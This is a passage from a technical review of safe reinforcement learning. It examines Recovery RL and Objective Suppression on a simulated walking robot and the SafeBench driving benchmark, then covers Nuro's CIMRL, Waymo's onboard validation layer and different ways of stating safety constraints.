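Zhou and colleagues published results for Objective Suppression only when added to Recovery RL. They found that it works better combined with other safe reinforcement learning methods. In the first experiment, a simulated four-legged robot has to walk to a target without hitting obstacles or falling over. Recovery RL already prevents most of the collisions in this task, so judging what suppression adds requires knowing how Recovery RL works.

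### Two policies and a handover

Recovery RL trains a task policy, which maximises the task reward and ignores safety, and a recovery policy, which only tries to reduce danger. Each step goes as follows:

1. The task policy proposes an action.
2. The safety critic estimates the risk of that action.
3. If the estimate is within a threshold, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise the recovery policy chooses a different one.
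4. The algorithm stores the outcome and updates the critic and both policies.

Suppose a car's task policy proposes to accelerate towards a cyclist, and the recovery policy brakes instead. The critic and the recovery policy learn from a stored record of the braking. The task policy learns from a relabelled record, which pairs its own proposal to accelerate with the actual result, a slower car and little progress. It can then learn that such proposals lose time. *Recovery RL* reports a test without this relabelling, in which the robot rarely completed its task.

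The threshold is easy to misread because the critic discounts future violations heavily. In one navigation task, the discount factor was 0.8 and the threshold was 0.3. A collision certain to happen in $k$ steps then has an estimated risk of $0.8^k$, which is above 0.3 only when $k$ is 5 or less, so the recovery policy has about five steps to prevent it. In a maze task with a discount factor of 0.5 and a threshold of 0.15, it has two. A higher discount factor gives earlier warning, but if it is too high, the high-risk region spreads until the critic no longer separates safe states from unsafe ones.

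The original paper tried two kinds of recovery policy. The model-free kind is a network trained to output the action with the lowest estimated risk. The model-based kind learns to predict how the robot will move, then plans a short sequence of actions with a low total risk.

Before the task begins, the critic and the recovery policy train on recorded examples of danger. Collecting these examples still requires breaking the constraints, but under supervision. For the navigation tasks, the researchers placed the simulated agent at random points and steered it into the nearest obstacle. For a task in which a gripper must lift one block without toppling its neighbours, they guided the gripper towards the block and added noise to its movements. The block-lifting dataset had 20,000 steps, of which 363 contained a violation.

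### What the original experiments found

The 2020 experiments compared Recovery RL with other methods, including a fixed penalty and several Lagrangian methods, on six simulated tasks and one physical one. In the physical task, a surgical research robot had to bring its tip within 2 mm of a target without touching obstacles. The main score was the number of successes plus 1, divided by the number of violations plus 1. Recovery RL scored 2 to 20 times higher than the next best method in simulation and 3 times higher on the physical robot, where each method had only three runs.

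The ratio exaggerates differences when violations are rare. With 300 successes, a single violation halves the score from 301 to about 150. The separate counts of successes and violations are more informative, and Recovery RL also did well on these. It was generally among the safest and most successful methods, although another method completed more lifts in a version of the block-lifting task where a second robot arm moved through the workspace. This was also the only task that combined two kinds of hazard, toppled blocks and collisions with the arm. The researchers merged them into one cost, so they never had to weight one hazard against the other.

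On the block-lifting task, performance dropped sharply without pre-training, but stopping the later updates to the critic and recovery policy did much less harm. A pre-training set of 1,000 steps was enough.

*Recovery RL* also reports the share of violations that occurred while the recovery policy was already in control. In the basic block-lifting task, this share was 95% for the model-free version and 98% for the model-based one, so the critic had nearly always detected the danger, though sometimes perhaps too late. A better recovery policy would help in this task. On the physical robot, the share was zero because the critic had failed to trigger the handover, so the robot needed a better critic.

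### What Zhou and colleagues changed

Zhou and colleagues dropped the pre-training and trained the critic only on the robot's own experience. An untrained critic's estimates are arbitrary, so the handover offers no reliable protection early on. The robot has to hit obstacles and fall over before the critic can predict either event. These failures do no damage in a simulator, but having to go through them on a physical robot removes a main reason for choosing Recovery RL. The Recovery RL baseline had no pre-training either, which is fair to both methods but may make the baseline considerably weaker than the original design.

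Their version has a critic for each constraint, and the recovery policy takes over when any critic's estimate exceeds the limit. The recovery policy is trained to minimise a weighted sum of the costs.

The researchers then applied the suppression update to both policies. In the task policy's update, the reward counts for less where predicted costs are high. The effect on the recovery policy is unclear, because the original recovery policy has no task reward to suppress. Taken literally, the formula adds a task reward to the recovery policy's update and shrinks that reward near danger. If the researchers left the reward out, the suppression factor has no effect, and the only change is that the update uses the square of each predicted cost. The paper does not specify which they did, and it includes no experiment with suppression on just one policy.

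### The Ant experiment

The robot, Ant, has eight powered joints and is a standard walking test in the physics simulator MuJoCo. Obstacles appear at random, and the two constraints are to avoid them and to avoid collapsing. Each method was trained in five separate runs of 20 million steps, each with a different random seed. The table gives averages and standard deviations, with rewards rounded to whole numbers.

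| Method | Task reward | Collisions | Collapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward penalty | 1,134 ± 321 | 69.70 ± 32.68 | 0.39 ± 0.10 |
| Recovery RL | 1,280 ± 143 | 6.47 ± 1.88 | 0.42 ± 0.20 |
| Objective Suppression, κ = 3 | 1,215 ± 143 | 4.36 ± 0.75 | 0.43 ± 0.08 |
| Objective Suppression, κ = 1 | 1,176 ± 172 | 2.93 ± 0.67 | 0.54 ± 0.12 |

The paper does not define the units. The collapse figures appear to be the share of runs that ended in a fall, and the collision figures appear to be averages per run. If so, the robot fell in roughly four out of ten runs under the first three methods, a poor result for a constraint meant to keep it upright.

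Recovery RL accounts for most of the improvement over the reward penalty, with 91% fewer collisions and 13% higher reward. Compared with Recovery RL, suppression reduced collisions by 33% with κ = 3 and by 55% with κ = 1. The apparent losses of reward were 5% and 8%, respectively. With κ = 1, the collapse figure also rose from 0.42 to 0.54.

Zhou and colleagues searched for reward penalty weights that would reduce collisions without giving up too much reward, but found none. They do not report the search results, so it is unclear how far collisions fell at the settings they rejected.

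### One recovery policy for two risks

The paper attributes the remaining collisions under Recovery RL partly to a conflict between the recovery policy's two jobs, avoiding obstacles and keeping the robot upright. With a high weight on avoiding collapse, the recovery policy ignored obstacles and collisions surged. With a low weight, the robot tended to collapse in front of obstacles, which avoided a collision but violated the other constraint. The paper describes this weight as extremely sensitive. It also attributes the collisions to a shortage of relevant data, since little of the recorded experience comes from the recovery policy's current behaviour and the policy therefore learns mostly from other actions.

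Zhou and colleagues claim that suppression eases this conflict and balances the two constraints. The squared risk term may explain how. Suppose the robot can crouch, with a predicted collapse cost of 0.6 and no collision cost, or sidestep, with a predicted cost of 0.3 for each. With equal weights, both actions have a total cost of 0.6. The sums of squares are 0.36 for crouching and 0.18 for sidestepping, so the squared term favours sidestepping, which spreads the cost across both constraints. These numbers are invented, and the paper does not test this explanation.

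The results give the claim only limited support. At κ = 3 the robot had fewer collisions and about as many collapses as under Recovery RL, which is consistent with a better balance. But collapses did not decrease under either suppression setting, and the reward penalty had the fewest. At κ = 1 the robot had fewer collisions but more collapses, which looks like the original conflict.

The comparison also includes only one weighting of Recovery RL's two costs. If the results are as sensitive to this weight as reported, a slightly different value might have produced about 4.4 collisions and a collapse figure of 0.43 without suppression. Showing that suppression strikes a better balance would require training Recovery RL with a range of weights and checking whether any of them matches suppression on both constraints.

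The five runs varied less with suppression. At κ = 3, it reduced the standard deviation of collapses from 0.20 to 0.08 and that of collisions from 1.88 to 0.75. We might expect this from a method that is less sensitive to its weights, but five runs are too few to establish a difference in spread.

### Why less suppression might give fewer collisions

In the published formula, κ = 1 suppresses the task reward less than κ = 3 does, so the robot should take more risks with κ = 1. In the experiment, however, it had a third fewer collisions with κ = 1 than with κ = 3, and a slightly lower average reward. Zhou and colleagues do not explain this result, and several explanations are consistent with it.

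The code may differ from the formula. The paper calls κ a "temperature", and a temperature usually divides the exponent instead of multiplying it. If the code divides by κ, then κ = 1 is the stronger setting, and the collision and reward figures are in the expected order.

Falls may also lower the collision count. The paper refers to "collapsed finishes", which suggests that a collapse ends the run, and a robot that falls early has less time to hit anything. In the extreme case where runs that end in a collapse contain no collisions, the other 57% of runs at κ = 3 would average $4.36/0.57\approx7.6$ collisions each. At the same rate, the overall average at κ = 1, where only 46% of runs avoid a collapse, would be about 3.5. This would account for more than half, but not all, of the gap between 4.36 and 2.93.

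Another possibility is that with less suppression, the task policy proposes riskier actions, so the recovery policy takes over more often and gets more practice. If the recovery policy tends to drop to the ground in front of obstacles, as the authors saw at some weights, more frequent handovers would mean fewer collisions, more collapses and less reward. All three columns fit this pattern, but the paper does not report how often the recovery policy was in control.

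Strong suppression might also remove a useful reason to avoid obstacles. Hitting one delays the walk to the target, so the task reward itself may favour going around. At a total predicted cost of 1, κ = 3 leaves 5% of the task reward signal and κ = 1 leaves 37%. Costs this high are plausible if a robot can collide repeatedly. The researchers may also have tuned the constraint weights separately for each κ, in which case the two rows differ in more than κ.

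Anyone who wants to use the method needs to know which of these is right, because they imply opposite advice on how to make a robot safer. Testing more values of κ and reporting the length of each run and the number of handovers would rule some of them out. Zhou and colleagues list a more thorough study of κ as future work.

### How much the five runs can establish

The averages overlap once variation between runs is considered. The intervals below come from applying Welch's method, a standard way to compare two averages with different spreads, to the published figures. This calculation assumes that the deviations are sample standard deviations and that results across runs roughly follow a bell curve.

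| Difference | Estimate | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer collisions with κ = 3 than Recovery RL | 2.11 | −0.2 to 4.4 |
| Fewer collisions with κ = 1 than Recovery RL | 3.54 | 1.2 to 5.8 |
| Fewer collisions with κ = 1 than κ = 3 | 1.43 | 0.4 to 2.5 |
| More collapses with κ = 1 than Recovery RL | 0.12 | −0.1 to 0.4 |
| Less reward with κ = 3 than Recovery RL | 64 | −145 to 273 |
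| Less reward with κ = 1 than Recovery RL | 104 | −128 to 336 |

The headline 33% reduction falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The evidence is stronger for the reduction at κ = 1 and for the unexpected difference between the two settings. Five runs are too few to tell whether collapses or reward actually got worse. The measured loss in reward was 5%, but the true loss could be zero or as much as 21%.

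The paper also likely contains a printing error. Before rounding, the reward deviations for Recovery RL and for κ = 3 are both 143.40, which is very improbable for separate sets of runs. The first version of the paper has the same pair, so the interval for reward at κ = 3 may be based on a wrong number. No independent reproduction of the experiment appears to have been published.

Neither version compares suppression with a Lagrangian method on this task. The omission matters because using an ordinary multiplier for each constraint is the obvious alternative. Recovery RL beat Lagrangian methods in its own experiments, but those experiments used pre-training and had only one constraint.

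### Evidence from another Ant

*SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026), a later paper, gives some idea of what a Lagrangian method can do on a similar robot. It trained a customised Ant for 8 million steps, with ten seeds per method and falls as the only constraint. It used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common policy-gradient algorithm, as its starting point.

| Method | Reward | Falls during training |
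|---|---|---|
| PPO, no safety method | 259 ± 100 | 37,600 ± 11,202 |
| Recovery RL, adapted to PPO | 76 ± 14 | 51,987 ± 7,168 |
| Constrained Policy Optimization | 1,153 ± 256 | 838 ± 152 |
| PPO with a Lagrange multiplier | 1,530 ± 368 | 3,586 ± 2,515 |
| SafeExplorer | 2,698 ± 237 | 866 ± 718 |

The adapted Recovery RL fell more often than PPO with no safety method, while the Lagrangian method fell far less and earned much more reward, though it still exceeded its own limit of 0.05 falls per run. These scores can't be compared directly with those of Zhou and colleagues, who used a different version of the task and counted different things. But they make the missing baseline harder to justify, particularly since suppression did not reduce collapses.

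The adapted version also differed substantially from the original, using a fixed, pretrained recovery policy and a safe region set by hand instead of a learned critic. PPO's update assumes that the policy being trained chose every action, so attributing the recovery policy's results to the task policy's proposed actions, as the original does, distorts the update. This relabelling is sound in the original because its learning algorithm can train on other policies' actions. Objective Suppression is also written as a policy-gradient rule, and Zhou and colleagues do not explain how they treat steps on which the other policy acted.

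Daneshmand and colleagues attribute the failure on Ant mainly to a weak recovery policy. In a test on one trained robot, the recovery policy brought the robot back to safety in only 70% to 91% of attempts, compared with 97% to 100% on two other simulated robots. The task policy kept entering dangerous states, the recovery policy kept failing, and the task policy never learned to avoid those states. On Go1, a simulated four-legged robot with a more reliable recovery policy, the same adaptation reduced falls from 17,458 to 1,753.

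Their method, SafeExplorer, leaves the recovery policy's actions out of the task policy's gradient but still counts the rewards that follow. It also trains the task policy to imitate the recovery policy, but only on successful attempts. On Ant, the full method reached the target score on all 10 seeds, while versions without the limit to successful attempts reached it on at most 2. With the recovery policy switched off after training, the robot still earned a reward of 3,124, so it had learned to stay upright largely without that policy's help.

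PPO had 43 times as many falls as SafeExplorer on Ant during task training, but only twice as many when Daneshmand and colleagues added the falls that occurred while training the recovery policy. SafeExplorer's advantage grows again if several later tasks reuse the same recovery policy. Daneshmand and colleagues also found that weak recovery policies on a two-legged robot led to about three times as many falls as PPO alone. They recommend measuring how often a recovery policy succeeds before training with it.

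### Newer designs for the handover

*SAC-Loco* (2025), a controller for four-legged robots, uses a critic to decide when to hand control to a recovery policy. It trains the critic by starting the recovery policy in dangerous situations and recording whether the robot recovers, so the handover depends on a direct estimate of whether recovery will work. A critic trained on the robot's general experience can predict danger without showing whether the recovery policy can deal with it.

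Human demonstrations can also address the shortage of recovery data, though collecting them takes more work. *SEVI* (2026) trained its recovery policy on recordings of human operators steering robots away from the edge of failure by remote control. The researchers collected 150 recordings for each simulated task and 200 for a physical robot that plugs in a USB connector. Similar recordings might have helped the recovery policy on Ant, which reportedly had too little relevant experience.

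*Bresa* (2025), a system for robots that work in contact with objects, keeps the pre-training that Zhou and colleagues removed. It trains the critic on simple recorded actions before the robot explores the task, then continues to update the critic. *Failure-Aware RL* (2026) uses a learned model of the world to predict costs over the next few steps and hands over control if those costs exceed a limit.

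*RECREG* (2026) changes the definition of a safe state. In Recovery RL, the critic predicts the risk of the task and recovery policies acting together, so a change in the task policy can change which states trigger a handover. RECREG lets the task policy act wherever the backup policy alone could keep the risk within the limit. It also trains the task policy for safety, rather than training it only to maximise reward and relying on corrections. RECREG presents this as important when reward and safety conflict, and uses it to prove that the task policy converges. Objective Suppression changes the task policy's training for a similar reason, but without such a proof.

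## Driving: a simulator benchmark and a company fleet

Zhou and colleagues designed Objective Suppression with driving in mind. Four of the six researchers worked at Nuro, a Californian company that develops self-driving software. They tested the method on SafeBench, a public set of simulated emergencies, and later on Nuro's data and vehicles. On SafeBench, suppression improved average safety more than it did on the walking robot, but it also reduced reward far more.

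### Simulated emergencies

*SafeBench* (Xu, Ding and colleagues, 2022) puts the rate of dangerous situations in ordinary traffic at about one per 30,000 miles, so testing a car on normal roads takes millions of miles. To avoid the uneventful driving, the benchmark stages an emergency on every route in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator.

The eight scenarios come from a US government catalogue of situations that lead to crashes. In two of them, a pedestrian or cyclist appears in the test car's path, either on a straight road or during a turn. Four take place at junctions: another driver runs a red light, an oncoming car goes straight while the test car turns left, a car crosses in front while the test car turns right, and two cars meet where there are no traffic lights. In the other two, the test car must overtake a slow vehicle with another car in the next lane, or use the opposite lane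 to pass an obstruction despite oncoming traffic.

Each scenario has ten routes with different road layouts. Four search algorithms adjusted details such as a cyclist's starting point or another car's path to make a crash more likely. Xu and colleagues ran the resulting 3,140 tests on four trained policies and kept the 2,352 in which at least two policies crashed. Collision rates on these tests are therefore far higher than on real roads and are useful only for comparing policies on the same tests.

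Zhou and colleagues' policy receives a bird's-eye image of the car's surroundings and four numbers describing the car's lane position, speed and distance from objects. SafeBench draws the image from the simulator's record of where everything is, so the policy is never exposed to sensor errors such as a camera missing a pedestrian.

The policy controls acceleration and steering. In the original benchmark, acceleration runs from −3 to 3, and the software divides a negative value by 8 to set the brake. The policy can therefore use at most 37.5% of full braking, so it has to react early. Zhou and colleagues do not mention changing this setting.

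The car earns the task reward for progress along the route. A collision, whether with a pedestrian or a kerb, counts as a cost and ends the run. Leaving the lane is a separate cost and doesn't end the run. For their own policies, Xu and colleagues instead combined everything into one reward, with a penalty of 1 for a collision or for leaving the lane and a penalty of 10 for speeding. A crash was therefore penalised a tenth as much as a moment of speeding, not counting any reward the car lost afterwards.

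The results also show that a safer policy can make more progress. Given bird's-eye images, a policy trained with PPO had 42 collisions per 100 tests, compared with 78 for one trained with soft actor-critic (SAC), another common algorithm. The PPO policy took 72% longer on the routes it finished, but it covered 76% of the average route, compared with 67% for the SAC policy, presumably because crashes interrupted fewer of its runs.

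### Fewer violations and a third less reward

Zhou and colleagues trained each method with three random seeds for 200,000 steps, a hundredth of the number used for the walking robot. They evaluated each method on 50 runs in different environments. The table gives averages and standard deviations, with rewards rounded to whole numbers and lane departures to one decimal place.

| Method | Task reward | Collisions | Lane departures |
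|---|---|---|---|
| Reward penalty | 159 ± 16 | 0.55 ± 0.06 | 63.0 ± 3.9 |
| Recovery RL | 125 ± 50 | 0.24 ± 0.16 | 33.4 ± 19.8 |
| Objective Suppression with Recovery RL | 83 ± 23 | 0.078 ± 0.008 | 13.0 ± 8.8 |

Adding suppression to Recovery RL reduced collisions by 68% and lane departures by 61%, but it also reduced reward by 33%. Zhou and colleagues call this a "small decrease" and claim in their introduction that the method at least halves violations without a significant sacrifice of reward. The averages support the claim about violations, but losing a third of the reward is not small. The combined method's reward was also 48% lower than that of the reward penalty.

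The three Recovery RL runs varied so much that both the loss of reward and the apparent safety gains from suppression may be due to chance. By the same calculation as for the walking robot, the approximate 95% interval for the change in reward runs from a gain of 64 to a loss of 147. The interval for collisions runs from 0.23 more to 0.56 fewer, and the one for lane departures from 21 more to 62 fewer.

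The comparison with the reward penalty is firmer. Objective Suppression had 0.33 to 0.62 fewer collisions, 31 to 69 fewer lane departures, and 29 to 124 less reward. But Recovery RL may account for much of this difference.

The collision figure of 0.078 is also hard to reconcile with the description of the test. A collision ends the run, so each run can have at most one. If each of the three trained policies drove 50 runs, the average must be a multiple of 1/150, and the nearest possible values are 0.073 and 0.080. The researchers may have used more runs than they report or counted collisions differently. The table has no units, so the lane figures could be steps spent outside the lane or some other measure of deviation.

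Zhou and colleagues also do not say which suppression strength they used, or which of the eight scenarios appeared in the 50 runs. Omitting the strength is a particular problem because the setting that should have been more cautious led to more collisions in the walking-robot experiment. They do not compare the method with a Lagrangian one in either experiment.

### Correcting for slower progress

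A car that covers less ground has fewer chances to hit anything. Dividing the violations by the reward roughly corrects for this.

| Method | Collisions per 100 units of reward | Lane departures per 100 units of reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reward penalty | 0.345 | 39.5 |
| Recovery RL | 0.192 | 26.7 |
| Objective Suppression with Recovery RL | 0.094 | 15.7 |

After the correction, suppression still reduces collisions by 51% and lane departures by 41% compared with Recovery RL. It therefore has fewer of both than a Recovery RL car that stays parked on one trip in three, which would earn about the same reward as the suppressed policy, with 0.16 collisions and 22 lane departures.

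Dividing by reward assumes that risk grows in proportion to progress, which is doubtful on SafeBench because each route is built around one staged emergency. If the emergency comes late in the route, a car that stops two-thirds of the way along never reaches it, and the division does not fully account for this. Dividing by reward also treats reward as distance, which the task description suggests but does not establish. The result combines the uncertainty of the two averages used to calculate it.

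The difference in total reward may understate the suppressed policy's loss of progress, because collisions cut short more of Recovery RL's runs and left it less time to earn reward. If collisions happen halfway through a run on average, Recovery RL drove for 88% of the available time and the suppressed policy for 96%. The suppressed policy then earned about 39% less reward per unit of driving time, compared with 33% less in total.

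The lane constraint could explain much of this loss. If the lane cost recurs at each step and the discount factor is 0.9, ten predicted steps outside the lane add up to a cost of about 6.5. Even with κ = 1, the task reward would keep only 0.15% of its weight. A car that has to enter the opposite lane to pass an obstruction would learn almost nothing from the progress it makes there, and could end up waiting behind the obstruction.

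The two scenarios that require overtaking or passing an obstruction make up a third of SafeBench's tests, although a planned lane change may not count as a departure. Results for each scenario would show whether the lost reward comes from these manoeuvres or from slower driving everywhere. This matters because an operator could accept a car that slows near pedestrians, but not one that stops behind every parked van.

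### Nuro's own data

The final version of Zhou and colleagues' paper adds a test on Nuro's proprietary driving data. Compared with Recovery RL alone, suppression increased the distance travelled and improved the collision rate by 2% and harsh braking by 38%. The researchers also report using the method on Nuro's real fleet.

On SafeBench, collisions fell by two-thirds and progress by one-third. On Nuro's data, collisions hardly changed, the car made more progress, and the main benefit was a smoother ride.

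*CIMRL* (Booher, Rohanimanesh and colleagues, 2024), a later paper from Nuro, suggests a reason. It notes that safe reinforcement learning can produce policies that change abruptly near a constraint's limit, and it uses suppression to soften the change. Recovery RL, for example, can switch policies within a single step, which in a car could mean braking hard. A suppressed task policy would already be more cautious as the risk rises, so switches should be rarer and less abrupt. This would reduce harsh braking and unnecessary stops without necessarily preventing many collisions. Neither paper reports how often switches occur, so the explanation is untested.

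The 2% improvement in collisions is also hard to interpret. It could mean that 100 collisions became 98, or that the collision rate fell by two percentage points. On the first reading, if the two methods were tested on separate random samples of traffic, each would need about 19,000 collisions before a 2% difference could be distinguished from chance. Testing both on the same scenes could reduce that number considerably. A 38% reduction in harsh braking could be distinguished from chance with only about a hundred events per method.

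Zhou and colleagues do not report the rates behind these percentages or how much the results varied between training runs. They also do not give the fleet's mileage, its collision record, or a comparison between vehicles with and without suppression. Nuro trusted the method enough to try it on real vehicles, but that does not show that suppression made them safer.

### Choosing among paths that people might drive

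CIMRL ("Combining IMitation and Reinforcement Learning") gives a fuller account of how Nuro trained its driving policies. Four of its eight authors also worked on Objective Suppression, and another, Ashwin Balakrishna, co-wrote *Recovery RL*.

The system simplifies the learning problem by separating the creation of paths from the choice between them. A model trained to imitate human drivers proposes several paths for the next few seconds, and a conventional planner can add more. Reinforcement learning then trains a policy to choose a path:

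1. A safety critic estimates the risk of each path.
2. If any paths are within the risk threshold, the task policy chooses among them.
3. If none are, the recovery policy chooses a path with the aim of minimising risk.

The original Recovery RL hands control to the recovery policy whenever the proposed action is too risky, whereas CIMRL does so only when every available path is too risky. The car can therefore reject a dangerous plan to overtake a cyclist and still make progress by following behind.

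CIMRL divides the task value of each path by a factor that grows with its risk. In one version that Booher and colleagues give, the suppressed value is

$$\frac{Q_{\text{task}}(s,a)}{\exp\!\big(\tau\,\lfloor Q_{\text{risk}}(s,a)/\rho\rfloor\big)},$$

where the brackets $\lfloor\;\rfloor$ round down to a whole number, $\rho$ sets the size of each step in risk, and $\tau$ sets how much suppression each step adds. With invented settings of $\rho=0.1$ and $\tau=1$, a path with a risk of 0.05 keeps its full value, one with a risk of 0.15 keeps 37% and one with a risk of 0.25 keeps 14%.

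The rounding makes the policy less sensitive to noise in the critic, since an estimate that varies between 0.02 and 0.08 has no effect on the value. But a real 8% risk also has no effect, so the designer has to choose a step size small enough that they are willing to ignore any risk below it.

Unlike in Objective Suppression, the suppressed values feed into the training targets for earlier decisions. Suppose a turn is safe in itself but leads to a junction where every path is risky. Suppression lowers the value of those paths, and training passes the reduction back to the turn, so the policy can learn to avoid the junction.

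Collisions are rare, so Booher and colleagues also trained the critics with Tree Backup, which works backwards through a recorded drive and updates the estimate for every decision in it. With the usual one-step training target, a crash changes the estimates for earlier decisions only after many updates. Tree Backup gives less weight to a recorded outcome if the current policy would probably have acted differently. If the policy would repeat each recorded action with probability 0.9, about 35% of the signal from a crash reaches the decision ten steps earlier, before discounting.

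Parts of the method would not work as published. When the estimated risk is within the threshold, the formula for the critic's target includes only the immediate cost. A critic trained this way could not learn that a seemingly safe approach leads to a collision several steps later. The pseudocode also trains the critic only on steps taken by the recovery policy, so the critic would not learn from collisions under the task policy. Nuro's actual code probably differs from both the formula and the pseudocode.

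CIMRL uses a single measure of risk, although the paper notes that it could be extended to several. Its results therefore do not show whether suppression can balance separate constraints.

Booher and colleagues first tested the system on Waymax, a simulator built from recordings of real traffic. The imitation model on its own followed the path to which it assigned the highest probability, while SAC used ordinary reinforcement learning.

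| Method | Collisions | Driving off the road |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation model alone | 41.29% | 14.22% |
| SAC | 18.03% | 24.73% |
| CIMRL | 16.76% | 21.65% |

CIMRL reduced collisions by 59% compared with imitation, but it drove off the road about one and a half times as often. Booher and colleagues call the off-road rate competitive, and attribute the high rate of violations to the imitation model, which sets its goals relative to the direction the car is facing. Small errors in direction build up until the goals lie off the road, leaving no good option for a policy that can only choose among the proposed paths. CIMRL was only slightly better than SAC on both measures. Without a version of CIMRL that omits suppression, we can't tell how much suppression contributed.

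Nuro then trained the system on hundreds of thousands of recorded and synthetic scenes, and tested it on 30,000 scenes chosen for their difficulty. The imitation baseline scores exactly 100% for both collisions and getting stuck, so the results are probably relative to it. If so, CIMRL had 18% fewer collisions and got stuck 45% less often. Nuro also tried adding paths from a conventional planner. These helped the car keep moving but also gave it more ways to crash, so it got stuck 83% less often than the baseline but had only 12% fewer collisions.

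The other vehicles in this test followed their recorded movements and did not react to the car. If the policy waits a second longer to pull away than the human driver did in the recording, the vehicle behind may drive into the car. The policy is therefore not at fault for some collisions, and the test penalises caution. Booher and colleagues acknowledge that even the best policy could not avoid every collision.

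The CIMRL paper labels this test "Real World", but the test took place in simulation. The paper says the results gave the team the confidence to run CIMRL policies on public roads, but it doesn't report how those policies performed there.

### Checking each path before the car follows it

Nuro has since switched from delivery robots to licensing its driving software, as The San Francisco Standard's *Uber to launch Bay Area robotaxi service next year* (2025) reported. In November 2026, Uber, Nuro and the carmaker Lucid were testing robotaxis without a safety operator in four cities south of San Francisco, according to Infobae's *Uber empezó a probar robotaxis sin nadie al volante* (2026). The companies had postponed the public launch from late 2026 to early 2027. Before removing the operator, Nuro tested the cars on public roads, in large-scale simulation and on a closed course in Las Vegas,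 where it staged situations such as pedestrians crossing and other drivers failing to give way.

Engadget's *Uber and Lucid start testing fully driverless rides for their robotaxis* calls the software an end-to-end system, which usually means one learned model handles everything from sensor data to driving decisions. But Nuro also lists "traditional system checks" on the learned system and a second driving system that runs in parallel as a backup. None of these accounts mentions Objective Suppression or CIMRL, so it is unclear whether Nuro's current vehicles use either.

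Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has published more about how it combines training with checks on the vehicle. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (December 2025) describes training the driving model by reinforcement learning in simulation, with rewards and penalties. A separate model, called the Critic, reviews simulated and real drives to find bad behaviour, which is a different job from that of a safety critic.

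In August 2026, Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* described another safeguard, a validation layer on board each car. The layer checks every path the driving model proposes against physical limits and traffic law, and blocks any that break a limit or risk a collision. Waymo describes the layer as independent of the driving model. The layer is partly learned, using techniques such as reinforcement learning alongside the fixed constraints.

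Suppose a car's planned path keeps it at 15 metres per second until it is 15 metres behind a stationary lorry. If the car can brake at 5 metres per second squared, it needs 22.5 metres to stop, so a physical check can reject the path at once. The check needs no examples of similar crashes and applies the same limit however rare the situation is. A policy trained with Objective Suppression may not learn to avoid this path if stationary lorries were rare in its training.

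An operator can widen the safety margin in a physical check with immediate effect, but changing the suppression strength requires retraining the policy.

But a check of this kind cannot replace safe training, because the car still needs a good path after the check rejects a bad one. If the model keeps proposing dangerous paths, the car will keep stopping and starting. The check also depends on what the car perceives. In the system Waymo described in 2025, the same underlying model generates the car's paths and some of the signals used to validate them. If that model fails to detect a pedestrian, the validation layer may too, unless it has another source of information.

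Waymo claims that its cars have fewer than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers in the areas where it operates. That figure covers the whole system, so it does not isolate the validation layer's contribution. Neither post reports how often the layer rejects a path, how many of those rejections are unnecessary, or how much time they add to a trip.

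## Other ways to limit risk in every state

The limit in a UCMDP, like a check on board the car, covers rare situations as well as common ones. It applies to the expected future cost, while other methods limit the probability of a breach, the total cost of a single run, or the cost of each step. These different limits can lead to very different behaviour.

### Four meanings of "everywhere"

Suppose a lorry blocks half of a car's lane. The lane cost is 1 for each second the car spends over the line, with no discounting, and the car has four plans:

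- Wait until the lorry leaves. This is worth 4 units of reward, and the car never crosses the line.
- Swing out alone, which is worth 7 and takes exactly 3 seconds over the line.
- Follow a queue of cars around the lorry, which is worth 8. After each second over the line, the car has a 50% chance of finding a gap and returning to its lane.
- Squeeze past inside the lane, which is worth 9. The car has a 5% chance of suddenly sliding over the line and getting stuck there for 20 seconds.

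| Plan | Reward | Expected future cost of at most 3 in every state | At most a 10% chance of leaving the lane | At most 3 seconds over the line on any run | No breach at any step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 4 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Swing out | 7 | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Follow the queue | 8 | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Squeeze past | 9 | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |

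The best permitted plan is the queue under a limit on expected future cost, and swinging out under a budget for every run. With the queue, the car spends 2 seconds over the line on average. Its chance of returning never changes, so the expected remaining time is still 2 seconds however long it has been out. But it has a 1 in 8 chance of needing more than 3 seconds, so a budget for every run rules out the queue.

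Before the car tries it, squeezing past has an expected cost of only 1 second. Once the car is stuck, the expected cost is 20 seconds, which breaks a limit that applies in every state. The probability rule allows the plan because it counts whether the car leaves its lane, not how long it stays out. An ordinary CMDP with a limit of 3 seconds per trip would allow all four plans.

The probability of at least one breach can't exceed the expected number of steps in breach. Wachi and colleagues explain that some methods therefore replace a limit on probability, which is hard to optimise directly, with a limit on expected cost. Meeting the new limit guarantees meeting the original one, but it can reduce the reward. To guarantee at most a 10% chance of leaving the lane, the new limit would hold the expected time over the line to 0.1 seconds. The car would then have to wait, earning 4 units instead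 of the 9 possible under the original rule.

### Why learning can flip between two policies

Lee, Sedwards and Czarnecki (2022), in *Recursive Constraints to Prevent Instability in Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, studied a limit on the probability of ever reaching a forbidden state. For every state $s$, they require

$$P^{\pi}(s)\le\theta,$$

where $P^{\pi}(s)$ is the probability of eventual failure under policy $\pi$ and $\theta$ is the limit. Where no action meets the limit, the policy should take the least dangerous one. This covers a car that can no longer stop in time, a situation that makes a UCMDP infeasible. The probability is undiscounted, so a distant collision counts as much as an imminent one.

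They also want a deterministic policy, which always takes the same action in the same state, because its behaviour is easier to explain. They show with a very small example that this requirement can prevent learning from settling.

In a simple example, a robot moves along a short track with a pit at the left end, a goal at the right end, and two positions between them. Beside the pit, the robot can try to move left or right, and it moves in the chosen direction 70% of the time. Beside the goal, it has no choice of action, and it reaches the goal 30% of the time and slips back 70%. Each step has a reward of −1, and the run ends at the pit or the goal.

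Falling into the pit is the quickest way to stop losing reward. From the position beside the pit, with a discount factor of 0.95, always moving left scores −1.59 and always moving right scores −2.99, so the safety limit has to stop the robot from choosing left. The table gives the risk of ending in the pit if the robot makes one move and then returns to its current policy.

| Current policy | Risk if it moves left now | Risk if it moves right now |
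|---|---|---|
| Always left | 88.6% | 73.4% |
| Always right | 82.4% | 58.8% |

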